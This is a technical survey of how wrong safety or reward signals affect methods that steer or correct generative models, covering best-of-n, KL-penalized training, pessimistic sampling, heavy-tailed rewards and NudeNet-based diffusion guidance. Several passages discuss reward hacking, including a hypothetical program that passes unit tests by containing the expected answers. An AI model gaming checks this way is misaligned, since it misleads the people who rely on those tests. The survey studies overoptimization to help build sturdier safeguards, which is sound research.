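# Steering a model through its inputs or correcting its outputs when the safety signal is wrong

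## Where a safety signal can act, and what it means for it to be wrong

Developers often guide a generative model away from certain outputs with a second model that scores what the first one produces. The second model may be a classifier for nudity or violence, a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer), or a language model prompted to act as a judge. It is a proxy for a judgement that nobody can make by hand on every output, and it is sometimes wrong. The true objective is the safety or quality that the proxy stands in for, which experimenters can only measure with another score that they trust more. How much harm a wrong proxy does depends partly on how developers use it. Input steering changes the model's input and then lets it generate as usual. Output correction adjusts, selects or filters what the model generates, or trains the model on it.

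NudeNet is an open-source detector that draws boxes around exposed body parts and gives each box a confidence. In *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Na, Kang and colleagues (2025) turned it into a safety score for the image generator Stable Diffusion by summing the confidences of the nudity boxes and negating the sum. They used the same score in two methods. Safe data guidance uses it to adjust the image directly while the image is still forming. Safe text embedding guidance uses it to adjust the vectors that encode the user's prompt, and the generator then draws from the altered vectors.

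NudeNet often misses nudity. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports a test on 300 easily recognizable nudes from each of several sources. The detector found at least one exposed body part in 73% of the nudes produced by image generators, but in only 58% of those from LAION, the web collection behind Stable Diffusion's training data. False alarms occurred in under 1% of the checks. If the safety score is the sum of the detector's confidences, an undetected nude scores zero, which is the best possible score and the same as a landscape's. Both methods above inherit this error, but it may not harm them equally.

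### How a condition becomes a distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw on the vectors at earlier positions. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. The system samples one, appends it to the text and repeats. A prompt $x$ therefore fixes a probability for every possible response $y$:

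$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

A diffusion model, by contrast, learns to remove noise that its developers have added to real data in known amounts, as Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over a series of steps (Na and colleagues mostly used 50). At each step the network takes in the noisy image $x_t$ and the prompt embedding $c$, the vectors that a separate text encoder has made from the prompt. It returns the direction in which the image would become more probable given that prompt, $\nabla_{x_t} \log q_t(x_t \mid c)$. The same calculation gives an estimate of the finished picture. NudeNet can be used on this estimate, but not on the half-noisy image itself, because the detector only gives meaningful results for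 clean images.

OpenAI built image generation into the language model GPT‑4o itself, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). Findings about Stable Diffusion's separate text embedding may therefore not apply to GPT‑4o or systems like it.

In both kinds of model the condition selects a distribution, and each output is one draw from it. The model before any intervention is the base model, and its distribution is the point of comparison. KL divergence measures how far a new distribution $p$ has moved from the base $p_0$:

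$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}\right].$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A filter that discards half of the base model's outputs and leaves the rest in proportion moves the distribution by $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, while one that keeps one output in a hundred moves it by about 4.6 nats.

### The places to intervene

- Prompt text: the developer adds or rewrites instructions, which the model processes like any other tokens.
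- Prompt embedding: an algorithm shifts the vectors that encode the prompt, which permits small changes that no rewording would produce.
- Activations: activation steering adds a fixed or computed vector to the model's internal activations, usually at a chosen layer.
- Denoising step: classifier guidance adds a classifier's gradient to the direction in which a diffusion model is already moving the image.
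- Selection: best-of-n samples n outputs and returns the one that the proxy scores highest.
- Weights: training on scored outputs changes the model's parameters, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely from then on.

Classifier guidance follows from Bayes' rule. The probability of an image given the prompt and given that it is safe is proportional to the probability of the image given the prompt, times the probability that this image is safe. Taking logarithms and gradients turns the product into a sum:

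$$\nabla_{x_t} \log q_t(x_t \mid c, \text{safe}) = \nabla_{x_t} \log q_t(x_t \mid c) + \nabla_{x_t} \log q_t(\text{safe} \mid x_t, c).$$

The base model supplies the first term on the right. For the second, safe data guidance applies the detector to the predicted finished picture and treats the detector's output as proportional to the probability of safety. The embedding method takes steps that increase the same detector score $g$, $c \leftarrow c + \rho \nabla_c g$, where $\rho$ sets the step size. These steps don't have to satisfy a formula like the one for safe data guidance.

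Selection and training have a shared description too. Uehara and colleagues show that a whole family of methods aims at the distribution

$$p^*(x) \propto p_0(x)\, \exp(r(x)/\beta),$$

where $r$ is the proxy's score. This is the distribution with the highest average score after subtracting $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model. A small $\beta$ means a hard push. Best-of-n pushes harder as n grows, though slowly: *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives the known upper bound on its KL divergence, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which comes to 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 5.9 for a thousand.

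Changes to a model's weights are harder to undo than changes made in the other places. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, compare methods of adapting language models and count fine-tuning as hard to reverse, while prompts and steering vectors can be removed immediately. A developer who discovers that a detector was biased can delete a steering vector, but if the bias has been trained into the weights, replacing the detector does not remove it.

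### What the proxy scores and what the correction changes

Safe text embedding guidance edits the prompt embedding, but its detector scores the predicted picture rather than the prompt, as in safe data guidance. The two methods make a useful comparison because they use the same proxy with the same input and differ only in where they apply the correction.

The reverse arrangement is common in products. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes checks on the request, on any input images and on the finished picture. The check on the request reads the prompt, but when it fires, the system refuses instead of steering the model. On prompts written to elicit sexual images, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models that the card covers, produced a safe image 10.4% of the time, the safeguards blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% got through as unsafe images. Most of the protection in that category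 therefore came from blocking rather than from the model drawing something else.

| Method | What the proxy scores | What the correction changes |
|---|---|---|
| Safe data guidance | Predicted finished image | The half-formed image |
| Safe text embedding guidance | Predicted finished image | The prompt embedding |
| Check on the request | Prompt text | Nothing; the system refuses |
| Best-of-n | Finished outputs | Which output the user gets |
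| Reinforcement learning | Finished outputs | The weights |

Activation steering can act on the input side or the output side, depending on which tokens it edits. In its simplest form, it replaces an activation $h$ with $h + \alpha z$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $z$ is often the average activation on texts that show some trait minus the average on texts that lack it. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists four choices in use: all prompt tokens, the last prompt token, all output tokens, or all tokens.

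On prompt tokens, the edit behaves much like a changed prompt, since both affect later tokens through attention. Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove a limited version of this in *One Token Can Be Enough*. Under certain conditions, shifting the activation of one existing token makes an attention head produce exactly the output it would have produced if the developer had added a token to the prompt. The proof covers a single layer with the rest of the context held fixed, so it falls well short of showing that the two interventions are equivalent in a whole model.

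When the edit is applied to response tokens, it changes each piece of the output as the model produces it, which is closer to how classifier guidance acts on an image as it forms. Some versions include their own detector. One method in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) checks each token's activation against a learned boundary and moves only those on the wrong side. Constant steering of the response also differs from prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a prompt changes the response's activations and found strong shifts at some tokens and almost none at others.

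The coefficient $\alpha$ is also a poor scale for comparing steering at different positions, because a value that is mild at one position can be the top of the range at another. In the *Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis* experiments with the model Gemma, the largest steering factor was 50 on output tokens, 5 on all prompt tokens and 3 on all tokens.

### Four kinds of error

A proxy can have the wrong shape and still rank outputs correctly. Na and colleagues give an example. Let $d$ be the distance of an output from the safest point, and suppose the true probability of safety falls off as $\exp(-\tfrac{1}{2}d^2)$ while the proxy falls off as $\exp(-\tfrac{1}{2}d^4)$. Both rank any two outputs the same way, so best-of-n returns the same output under either. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) notes that a training objective derived from best-of-n is also unaffected, because it depends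 only on the ranking. But a method that follows the gradient of the log score can push outputs by the wrong amount. At distance $d$, the correct push has size $d$ and the proxy's push has size $2d^3$, which is eight times the correct size at $d = 2$ and half the correct size at $d = \tfrac{1}{2}$.

Random noise is error unrelated to what the output contains. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models it as random flips of the correct label, with one rate for bad outputs that pass (false positives) and another for good outputs that fail (false negatives). In coding tasks, a false positive is a wrong program that earns a reward, and a false negative is a correct program that doesn't. These flips partly cancel over many training examples. They cancel less in a single choice of the top-scoring output from a large batch, since that output may have scored highest by chance.

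A systematically biased signal makes the same error each time on the same kind of output, so more samples do not help. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) ran NudeNet's safe-or-unsafe classifier, a different tool from the box-drawing detector, on 3,173 artistic nudes. It flagged 8.3% of the female nudes and 5.5% of the male ones as unsafe. It also flagged 34.7% of 143 contemporary works that social media platforms had censored. These flags count as errors because Riccio and colleagues assume that artistic nudity is safe. A company that wants no nudity has a different true objective and would count them as correct.

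The last kind of error is the rare output that scores far too high. For example, a model might write, once in every 10,000 attempts, a program that passes every unit test because it contains the expected answers. This flaw barely affects the tests' measured accuracy. The chance that such a program is among the candidates is 0.1% with best-of-10 and 63% with best-of-10,000, and if it outscores every legitimate program, it is selected whenever it appears. Training can also find such programs and then make them common. Behaviour that earns a high proxy score without meeting the true objective is called reward hacking.

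The kind of error matters more than the overall error rate. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on reinforcement learning with imperfect verifiers, reports that random errors mostly delay learning, systematic errors that the model cannot trigger lower accuracy gradually or have bounded effects, and false positives that the model can exploit lead to plateaus or collapse. It also cites a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialized reward models but trained better models.

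### Two curves for graceful degradation

A method degrades gracefully if the loss on the true objective grows slowly and stays bounded as conditions get worse. Conditions can get worse in two ways, and each has its own loss curve.

A quality curve holds the method and its strength fixed and plots the true objective against the quality of the proxy. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) contains one, in which training reached a peak unit-test reward of 0.892 with false-positive and false-negative rates both at 5%, 0.869 with both at 30%, and 0.781 with both at 50%. At 50% each, the label carries no information about correctness, so the entire drop from a nearly clean signal to a worthless one is only 0.11, which is a caveat to how gentle the curve looks. Most of the results in the table also come from single runs.

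The strength curve plots the true objective against how strongly the method optimizes a fixed proxy. Strength can be measured by the n in best-of-n, the guidance scale, the number of training steps, or the KL divergence where a common axis is needed. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy score keeps rising with strength while the true objective falls.

The quality curve can hide a problem that appears on the strength curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) plots a trusted "gold" reward against $M$, the number of comparisons behind each proxy, and finds a smooth rise that fits $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$. But each point is the best result over all the values of n tried. Someone without a gold reward cannot choose n that way, and the plot doesn't show how much they would lose by setting n too high. The same problem arises with the hard-coded program. Adding that flaw to the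 tests hardly changes the quality curve at n = 10, and the trouble appears only on the strength curve, at large n.

A method can also tolerate increases in strength but do badly when the signal's quality drops. One example is a steering vector with a small cap on its length, computed from mislabelled examples so that it points toward the wrong trait. Once the vector reaches the cap, requesting more strength has no effect, so the strength curve is flat. The quality curve is poor because each bad label turns the vector further from the correct direction. A method that ignored the proxy would be flat on both curves without making anything safer, so a curve's height relative to the base model matters as much as its slope.

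## Theory of picking or reweighting outputs with a wrong score

Theorists often judge output correction against an ideal target, the distribution that a method would reach with unlimited computation. The usual target is the exponentially reweighted distribution introduced earlier, written here with the constant $Z$ that makes the probabilities sum to one:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(x)\, \exp(r(x)/\beta).$$

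Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence, and $p^*$ is the posterior. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty approximates this posterior, because its objective equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$ plus a constant. Without the penalty, the optimal model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring output, which would ruin it as a generative model even if the score were perfect.

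Filtering fits the same scheme, because a system that discards unacceptable outputs and samples again draws from a posterior in which the evidence is 1 for acceptable outputs and 0 for the rest. Korbak and colleagues use this common description to separate failures caused by a wrong target from failures caused by a method that approximates the target badly, and more computation helps only with the second kind.

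To see what a wrong score does to the target, write the proxy as $r = v + e$, where $v$ is the true reward and $e$ is the error. The target becomes

$$p^*(x) \propto p_0(x)\, \exp(v(x)/\beta)\, \exp(e(x)/\beta).$$

An error that is the same for every output cancels in $Z$. Any other error changes the odds between outputs exponentially. Suppose the base model writes a certain harmful output once in 10,000 attempts, and the proxy wrongly scores it 5 points above everything else. The target gives that output a probability of 1.5% with $\beta = 1$ and 69% with $\beta = 0.5$. A developer who halves $\beta$ to get a somewhat stronger effect can therefore turn a minor problem into a model that writes the harmful output most of the time.

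### What the KL divergence leaves open

For best-of-n, the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 4.55 for n = 256. Many papers treated it as the exact KL divergence until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the true KL never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when the n samples are unlikely to contain repeats, which is probably the case with long texts.

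A small KL does not guarantee a small loss, because KL measures how far the output distribution moves, not whether the outputs improve. In the same toy model, if the proxy gives the worse of the two outputs the higher score, best-of-10 returns that output 99.9% of the time, and the KL is still below 0.69 nats.

The KL figure is also a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. If a harmful output has a base probability of one in a million, a KL limit of 1.84 nats would allow a trained model to produce it about 16% of the time. Best-of-16 has the same KL limit but can produce the output at most 16 times in a million, because one of the 16 samples has to contain it. In general, best-of-n multiplies the probability of any output by at most n. This protects against rare harms much better than the KL figure suggests, although the protection weakens as n grows.

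### Why coverage matters

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much true reward a method can recover if it can only sample from the base model, look up the samples' probabilities and score them with a flawed proxy. They measure the flaw by the mean squared error over the base model's own outputs:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_0}\left[(r(x) - v(x))^2\right].$$

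They then pick a better distribution $q$ to compete with, such as the base model restricted to its correct answers. The coverage coefficient

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p_0(x)}\right]$$

captures how rare $q$'s outputs are under the base model. A large $C$ means poor coverage. If the base model answers correctly 5% of the time and $q$ contains only those answers, $C$ is 20.

Huang and colleagues prove that no method can escape a loss of a certain size in the worst case. For every method, and for any $C$ of at least 16 that the base model allows, there is a true reward and a proxy with error $\varepsilon$ for which the method falls short of $q$ by at least

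$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is 0.25. This is because the average error over the base model's outputs can be small even when the error is large in a small region. A proxy that is exactly right on 99% of outputs and wrong by a full point on the other 1% has $\varepsilon = 0.1$. If the good outputs lie in that 1%, the proxy is useless for finding them, however many samples are drawn.

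Best-of-n can do worse than this limit. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, Huang and colleagues bound its shortfall by

$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term reflects the risk that no good output has turned up yet, and it shrinks as n grows. The second term reflects the risk that the proxy overrates the output it selects, and it increases with n. If a group of outputs has a combined base probability of $1/n$, there is a good chance that at least one of them appears among n samples, and the proxy can overrate that group by $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ without exceeding its average error. Huang and colleagues construct problems in which the loss does grow like the second term, so more samples do harm once n passes a critical value. Their bound is lowest when n is on the order of $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithms. Even with the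 best choice of n, the shortfall can scale as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ instead of $\varepsilon$, which is ten times as large when $\varepsilon = 0.001$, ignoring constants.

The difficulty is that n determines both how many outputs the method searches and how heavily it relies on the proxy.

### Pessimism

Huang and colleagues separate the two jobs with a principle from reinforcement learning called pessimism, which is to rely on an estimate less where there is less evidence for it. Here the poorly supported outputs are those that the base model rarely produces. Their method replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, and its target is

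$$p_\chi(x) = p_0(x)\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{r(x) - \lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Outputs that score below $\lambda$ disappear. Above $\lambda$, the weight grows in proportion to the score instead of exponentially. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, this target multiplies an output's probability by at most 11, whereas the exponential target can multiply it by up to about 22,000.

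The choice of divergence has a specific justification. For any distribution $p$, the proxy's average error obeys

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,|r(x) - v(x)| \le \sqrt{C(p)\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $C(p)$ is the coverage coefficient of $p$ itself. The chi-squared divergence of $p$ from the base model is $(C(p) - 1)/2$. So the penalty falls on the quantity that determines how wrong the proxy can be, on average, on the outputs that users will get.

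The method needs no training and has three steps:

1. Draw n outputs from the base model and score them.
2. Compute $\lambda$ from these scores, so that the average weight is 1.
3. Go through the candidates in turn, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

The third step is rejection sampling, where n controls only the amount of computation and $\beta$ controls how heavily the method relies on the proxy. With $\beta$ near $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$, the shortfall matches the lower bound up to a constant, and raising n further cannot push the result below the guaranteed level. But the developer usually knows neither $\varepsilon$ nor $C$, so $\beta$ is still hard to choose.

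Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with the small language model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 candidates per problem. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model for four reward models.

| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-n | Pessimistic sampling |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.61 ± 1.13 | +0.87 ± 0.94 |
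| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.10 ± 1.08 | +5.61 ± 0.92 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.12 ± 0.95 | +12.03 ± 0.90 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.12 ± 0.96 | +12.44 ± 0.88 |

Pessimism turned a clear loss into roughly no change with the weakest reward model and brought no benefit with the two largest. The setup also favoured pessimism, since Huang and colleagues used the best $\beta$ they found but kept n at 8,192. With the OASST model, best-of-n improved accuracy at small n before it fell, so a developer with labelled answers could have avoided the loss by choosing a smaller n. Small gaps are consistent with the theory, because on tasks like this one, where an answer is simply right or wrong, a well-chosen n already brings best-of-n close to the optimum.

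When the proxy is good, pessimism misses some excellent outputs that best-of-n would have picked. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) therefore sets the degree of pessimism separately for each prompt. Its analysis favours best-of-n when very few candidates score near the maximum and pessimism when many do. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also argues for pessimistic selection, using a model with normally distributed rewards.

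### The shapes a strength curve can take

Huang and colleagues' bounds describe the worst case for a given average error. To predict what will happen with a particular proxy, one needs to know where along its ranking the errors lie. Sort the base model's outputs by proxy score, let $u$ be an output's percentile on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward at that percentile. The average true reward of best-of-n is then

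$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n\, u^{n-1}\, du.$$

As n grows, the weight $n u^{n-1}$ concentrates near $u = 1$. At n = 64, nearly half of the returned outputs come from the top 1% of the ranking, so a rare flaw, such as the program with the expected answers built in, is most harmful at large n.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) derives four regimes from the slope of $Q$ at the two ends of the ranking.

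| Regime | Slope of $Q$ at the bottom | Slope of $Q$ at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | Upward | Upward |
| Rise, then fall | Upward | Downward |
| Immediate decline | Downward | Downward |
| Decline, then gain | Downward | Upward |

The curve can have more than one turning point, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one for any bounded true reward. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that $V$ has no more turning points than $Q$, which allows $V$ to have several when $Q$ does. Suppose outputs scoring between the 50th and 90th percentiles are good, those between the 90th and 99.9th are bad, the top 0.1% are good again and the bottom half is bad. Best-of-3 then returns a good output 61% of the time, best-of-45 only 5%, and best-of-5,000 99%. The four regimes cover every case only if $Q$ has at most one turning point.

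To choose the strength of selection, Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm called HedgeTune. It takes a sample of outputs with both proxy scores and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and searches for the n at which the derivative of $V$ is zero:

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

The algorithm also tunes soft best-of-n, which draws one of the n candidates at random with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\lambda r)$ (this $\lambda$ is a strength setting, unrelated to the one above). A third option, best-of-Poisson, draws the number of samples at random. If proxy scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the exponential target's at the same average score. It can therefore approximate KL-penalized training without the computation that training requires.

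In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. When they reversed it only for the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-n earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onward. They also trained small reward models on preference labels, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were wrong. When the resulting proxy was negatively related to the true reward throughout, the best setting was $\lambda = 0$, which means ignoring the proxy.

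HedgeTune's weakness is that it needs true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating it once with a stronger judge that would be too expensive to run on every output. That judge is also a proxy, so the calibration is only as accurate as the judge is on outputs in the top percentiles.

Gui and colleagues looked for harmful tails in public data on 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations, all on a Python programming benchmark, the answers in the top eighth of the ranking were worse than the average answer. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and then fell by 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With another, InternLM2-7B, selection lowered accuracy from the start, by 17.1 points. Gui and colleagues then used half of the data to set a cap on n and the other half to test it. Compared with best-of-32, the cap gained about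 9 points in the six bad combinations but less than 1 point on average over all 65. Harmful tails were uncommon in these data, though a pool of 32 answers cannot reveal a defect that appears only at n = 1,000.

### Heavy and light tails

The KL penalty fails most seriously when extreme proxy scores are not rare enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above $t$ falls more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every $a > 0$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the base model's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, an output distribution can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

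Raising the combined probability of all outputs that score above $t$ to $c/t$ adds at least about $c$ to the average score. Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$ and $c$ is 10. At $t = 1{,}000$, the combined probability rises from one in a billion to 1%, and the KL is 0.15 nats. At $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, it rises to one in 100,000, and the KL is 0.0003 nats. The average score goes up by more than 10 in both cases. If the chance of a score above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, the KL would be about 10 nats however large $t$ is.

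The resulting model behaves like the base model, except that it very occasionally produces an output with an enormous proxy score. If the true reward has no heavy upper tail, the model's average true reward ends up no higher than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Strengthening the KL penalty does not rule it out, because such a model has almost no KL divergence from the base model.

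The theorem shows that such solutions exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that an ordinary run with a fixed penalty would increase both the score and the KL, which could still improve the true reward. They also note that the failure can't happen if the proxy has a maximum score. The scores of the two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but using the best one 1% of the time would have added 13.35 nats of KL and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

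Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. Limiting this divergence keeps the average proxy score finite for the heavy-tailed distributions they study. They also show that the average proxy score under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of $\log n$. So, unlike the construction above, best-of-n can't raise the score without limit while keeping KL close to zero.

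Optimizing against a wrong score works much better when the score's error has light tails and is independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit, provided the true reward has no maximum. For best-of-n with a true reward that does have a maximum, Gui and colleagues show that the result as n grows depends on the error's distribution. With normally distributed error, the true reward approaches its maximum. With Laplace error, whose tails fall exponentially, it levels off above the base model's average. With heavy-tailed error, it returns to the base model's average, the same as with no selection.

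Independence is a strong assumption, and a safety proxy could easily violate it. Harmful outputs may be more varied than harmless ones, or a user may have disguised them on purpose, and either would make their scores more erratic. Suppose half of the base model's outputs are good, with scores distributed normally around 1 with standard deviation 1, and half are bad, with scores distributed normally around 0 with standard deviation 2. The proxy ranks a good output above a bad one 67% of the time. Among outputs that score above 1, 62% are good. Above 3, only 25% are good, and above 5, fewer than 1% are. Best-of-n with a large n would therefore almost always return a bad output, even though the errors are light-tailed.

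Gui and colleagues prove the general version of this result, and *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by comparing the upper tails of the scores of correct and incorrect answers. Kwa and colleagues give a related example in which the proxy is right on average at every level of true reward, but selecting by it still brings no gain in the limit. They suspect that this kind of dependence between the proxy's error and the true reward explains why overoptimization appears in experiments even when the reward model looks light-tailed.

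NudeNet's safety score can't exceed zero. This rules out the heavy-tailed case, but missed nudes still tie with harmless pictures for the top score. Suppose half of a model's images for some prompt are nudes and the detector finds a random 73% of them, the rate for generated images in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*. Ignoring false alarms, missed nudes then make up 21% of the images with a score of zero. If the system breaks ties at random, best-of-4 lowers the share of nudes from 50% to 23%, and as n grows, the share approaches 21%. The loss from the detector's errors stays bounded here because selection only chooses among images the base model would have drawn and can't make missed nudes more common relative to harmless pictures.

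## Theory of steering through the input with the same wrong score

Guidance acts while the model is generating a picture, so unlike selection, it can produce pictures the base model rarely would. A wrong score therefore does a different kind of damage under guidance. We can use the two guidance methods of Na and colleagues to work out how much that damage depends on where the correction is applied.

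### From a detector score to a push

A noisy image mixes a finished picture $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ rises from near 0 to 1 as generation proceeds. Safe data guidance needs the probability that $x_t$ will end up as a safe picture. Many finished pictures are still possible at that stage, so the probability is an average over them:

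$$q_t(\text{safe} \mid x_t, c) = \mathbb{E}\left[q(\text{safe} \mid x_0) \mid x_t, c\right] \propto \mathbb{E}\left[g(x_0) \mid x_t, c\right].$$

The last step assumes that the detector score $g$ is correct up to a constant factor, which disappears when one takes the gradient of the logarithm. Computing the average would require finishing many pictures from every noisy image. Na and colleagues therefore replace the average score with the score of the average picture. A standard result called Tweedie's formula gives the average picture from the network's output $s$:

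$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,s(x_t, c, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

Safe data guidance then denoises with $s + \nabla_{x_t} \log g(\hat{x}_0)$ instead of $s$.

Safe text embedding guidance starts from the same average score and makes the same replacement, but it treats the result as a function of the embedding and climbs it. It denoises with

$$s\big(x_t,\; c + \rho \nabla_c\, g(\hat{x}_0),\; t\big).$$

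The chain rule shows what the methods share:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log g(\hat{x}_0) = \frac{1}{g}\left(\frac{\partial \hat{x}_0}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla g(\hat{x}_0), \qquad \nabla_c\, g(\hat{x}_0) = \left(\frac{\partial \hat{x}_0}{\partial c}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla g(\hat{x}_0).$$

Both methods use $\nabla g(\hat{x}_0)$, which contains the detector's mistakes. The matrix multiplying this gradient determines which parts of it affect the update. For example, the gradient may point toward a faint pixel pattern that happens to fool the detector. If no change to the embedding would make the model draw that pattern, the matrix for $c$ removes that part of the gradient, which is one argument for steering the embedding.

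But data guidance has a filter too. *Diffusion-Based Posterior Sampling* (Porteous, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same rule under the name DPS. The rule's matrix is proportional to the covariance of the finished pictures that are still possible, and near the end of generation it passes only changes that run along the set of realistic images. The embedding's filter may well be stricter in a real generator, but the derivation doesn't establish that.

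### What Theorem 1 proves

Na and colleagues' main theoretical result expands the effect of one embedding update in powers of $\rho$:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log q_t(x_t \mid c + \rho \nabla_c g_t) = \nabla_{x_t} \log q_t(x_t \mid c) + \nabla_{x_t}\left\{\rho\, \nabla_c g_t^{\top}\, \nabla_c \log q_t(x_t \mid c)\right\} + O(\rho^2),$$

where $g_t$ is the average score given $x_t$ and $c$. The proof is a first-order Taylor expansion of $\log q_t$ in $c$, followed by a gradient in $x_t$. The middle term looks like classifier guidance, with the product in braces as the log probability of safety. That product is large for images that become more likely when the embedding moves in the direction the detector favours. Na and colleagues conclude that the method preserves the base model's distribution while it guides generation toward safer outputs.

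The theorem supports a weaker claim. It holds for any smooth $g$, so it doesn't limit the harm from a wrong one. It is also accurate only for a single update with small $\rho$, whereas the algorithm carries the moved embedding over to the next step and moves it again. With 50 denoising steps and updates in the middle 80% of them, a common setting in the paper, the embedding can move 40 times. The algorithm as written doesn't limit the total distance. It only has a threshold that skips the update when the detector's unsafe score is low, and the score is also low when the detector has missed something.

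A further mismatch comes from the gradient itself. The moved embedding depends on $x_t$, and the theorem differentiates through that dependence. The algorithm hands the moved embedding to the network as a fixed input. By the product rule, the theorem's guidance term has two parts:

$$\rho\left(\frac{\partial\, \nabla_c \log q_t}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_c g_t \;+\; \rho\left(\frac{\partial\, \nabla_c g_t}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_c \log q_t.$$

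The algorithm produces only the first part, so the method Na and colleagues run differs somewhat from classifier guidance.

The earlier method that this one builds on puts more limits on its updates. In *Diffusion Adaptive Text Embedding for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Na, Park and colleagues (2025) adjust the embedding to make pictures match their prompts better. They divide the gradient by its own length, so that every update has length $\rho$. When an update starts from the previous embedding, they add a penalty on the distance from the original embedding. Increasing $\rho$ still made results worse in some ranges, which they attribute to the Taylor approximation.

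Their measurements also suggest that repeated updates add up slowly. In about 85% of pairs of time steps, the update directions had a cosine similarity below 0.1, meaning they were nearly perpendicular. Forty perpendicular steps of length $\rho$ end about $6.3\rho$ from the start, compared with $40\rho$ for steps in one direction. However, neighbouring steps pointed partly the same way, and a detector that makes the same mistake at every step might align them further.

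Na, Park and colleagues also replaced the gradient with a random vector. The resulting pictures had a preference score of 0.2136, compared with 0.2132 for the unchanged embedding, and a standard measure of image quality didn't change. Random errors in the direction therefore seem fairly harmless at that step size, although a purely random signal doesn't help.

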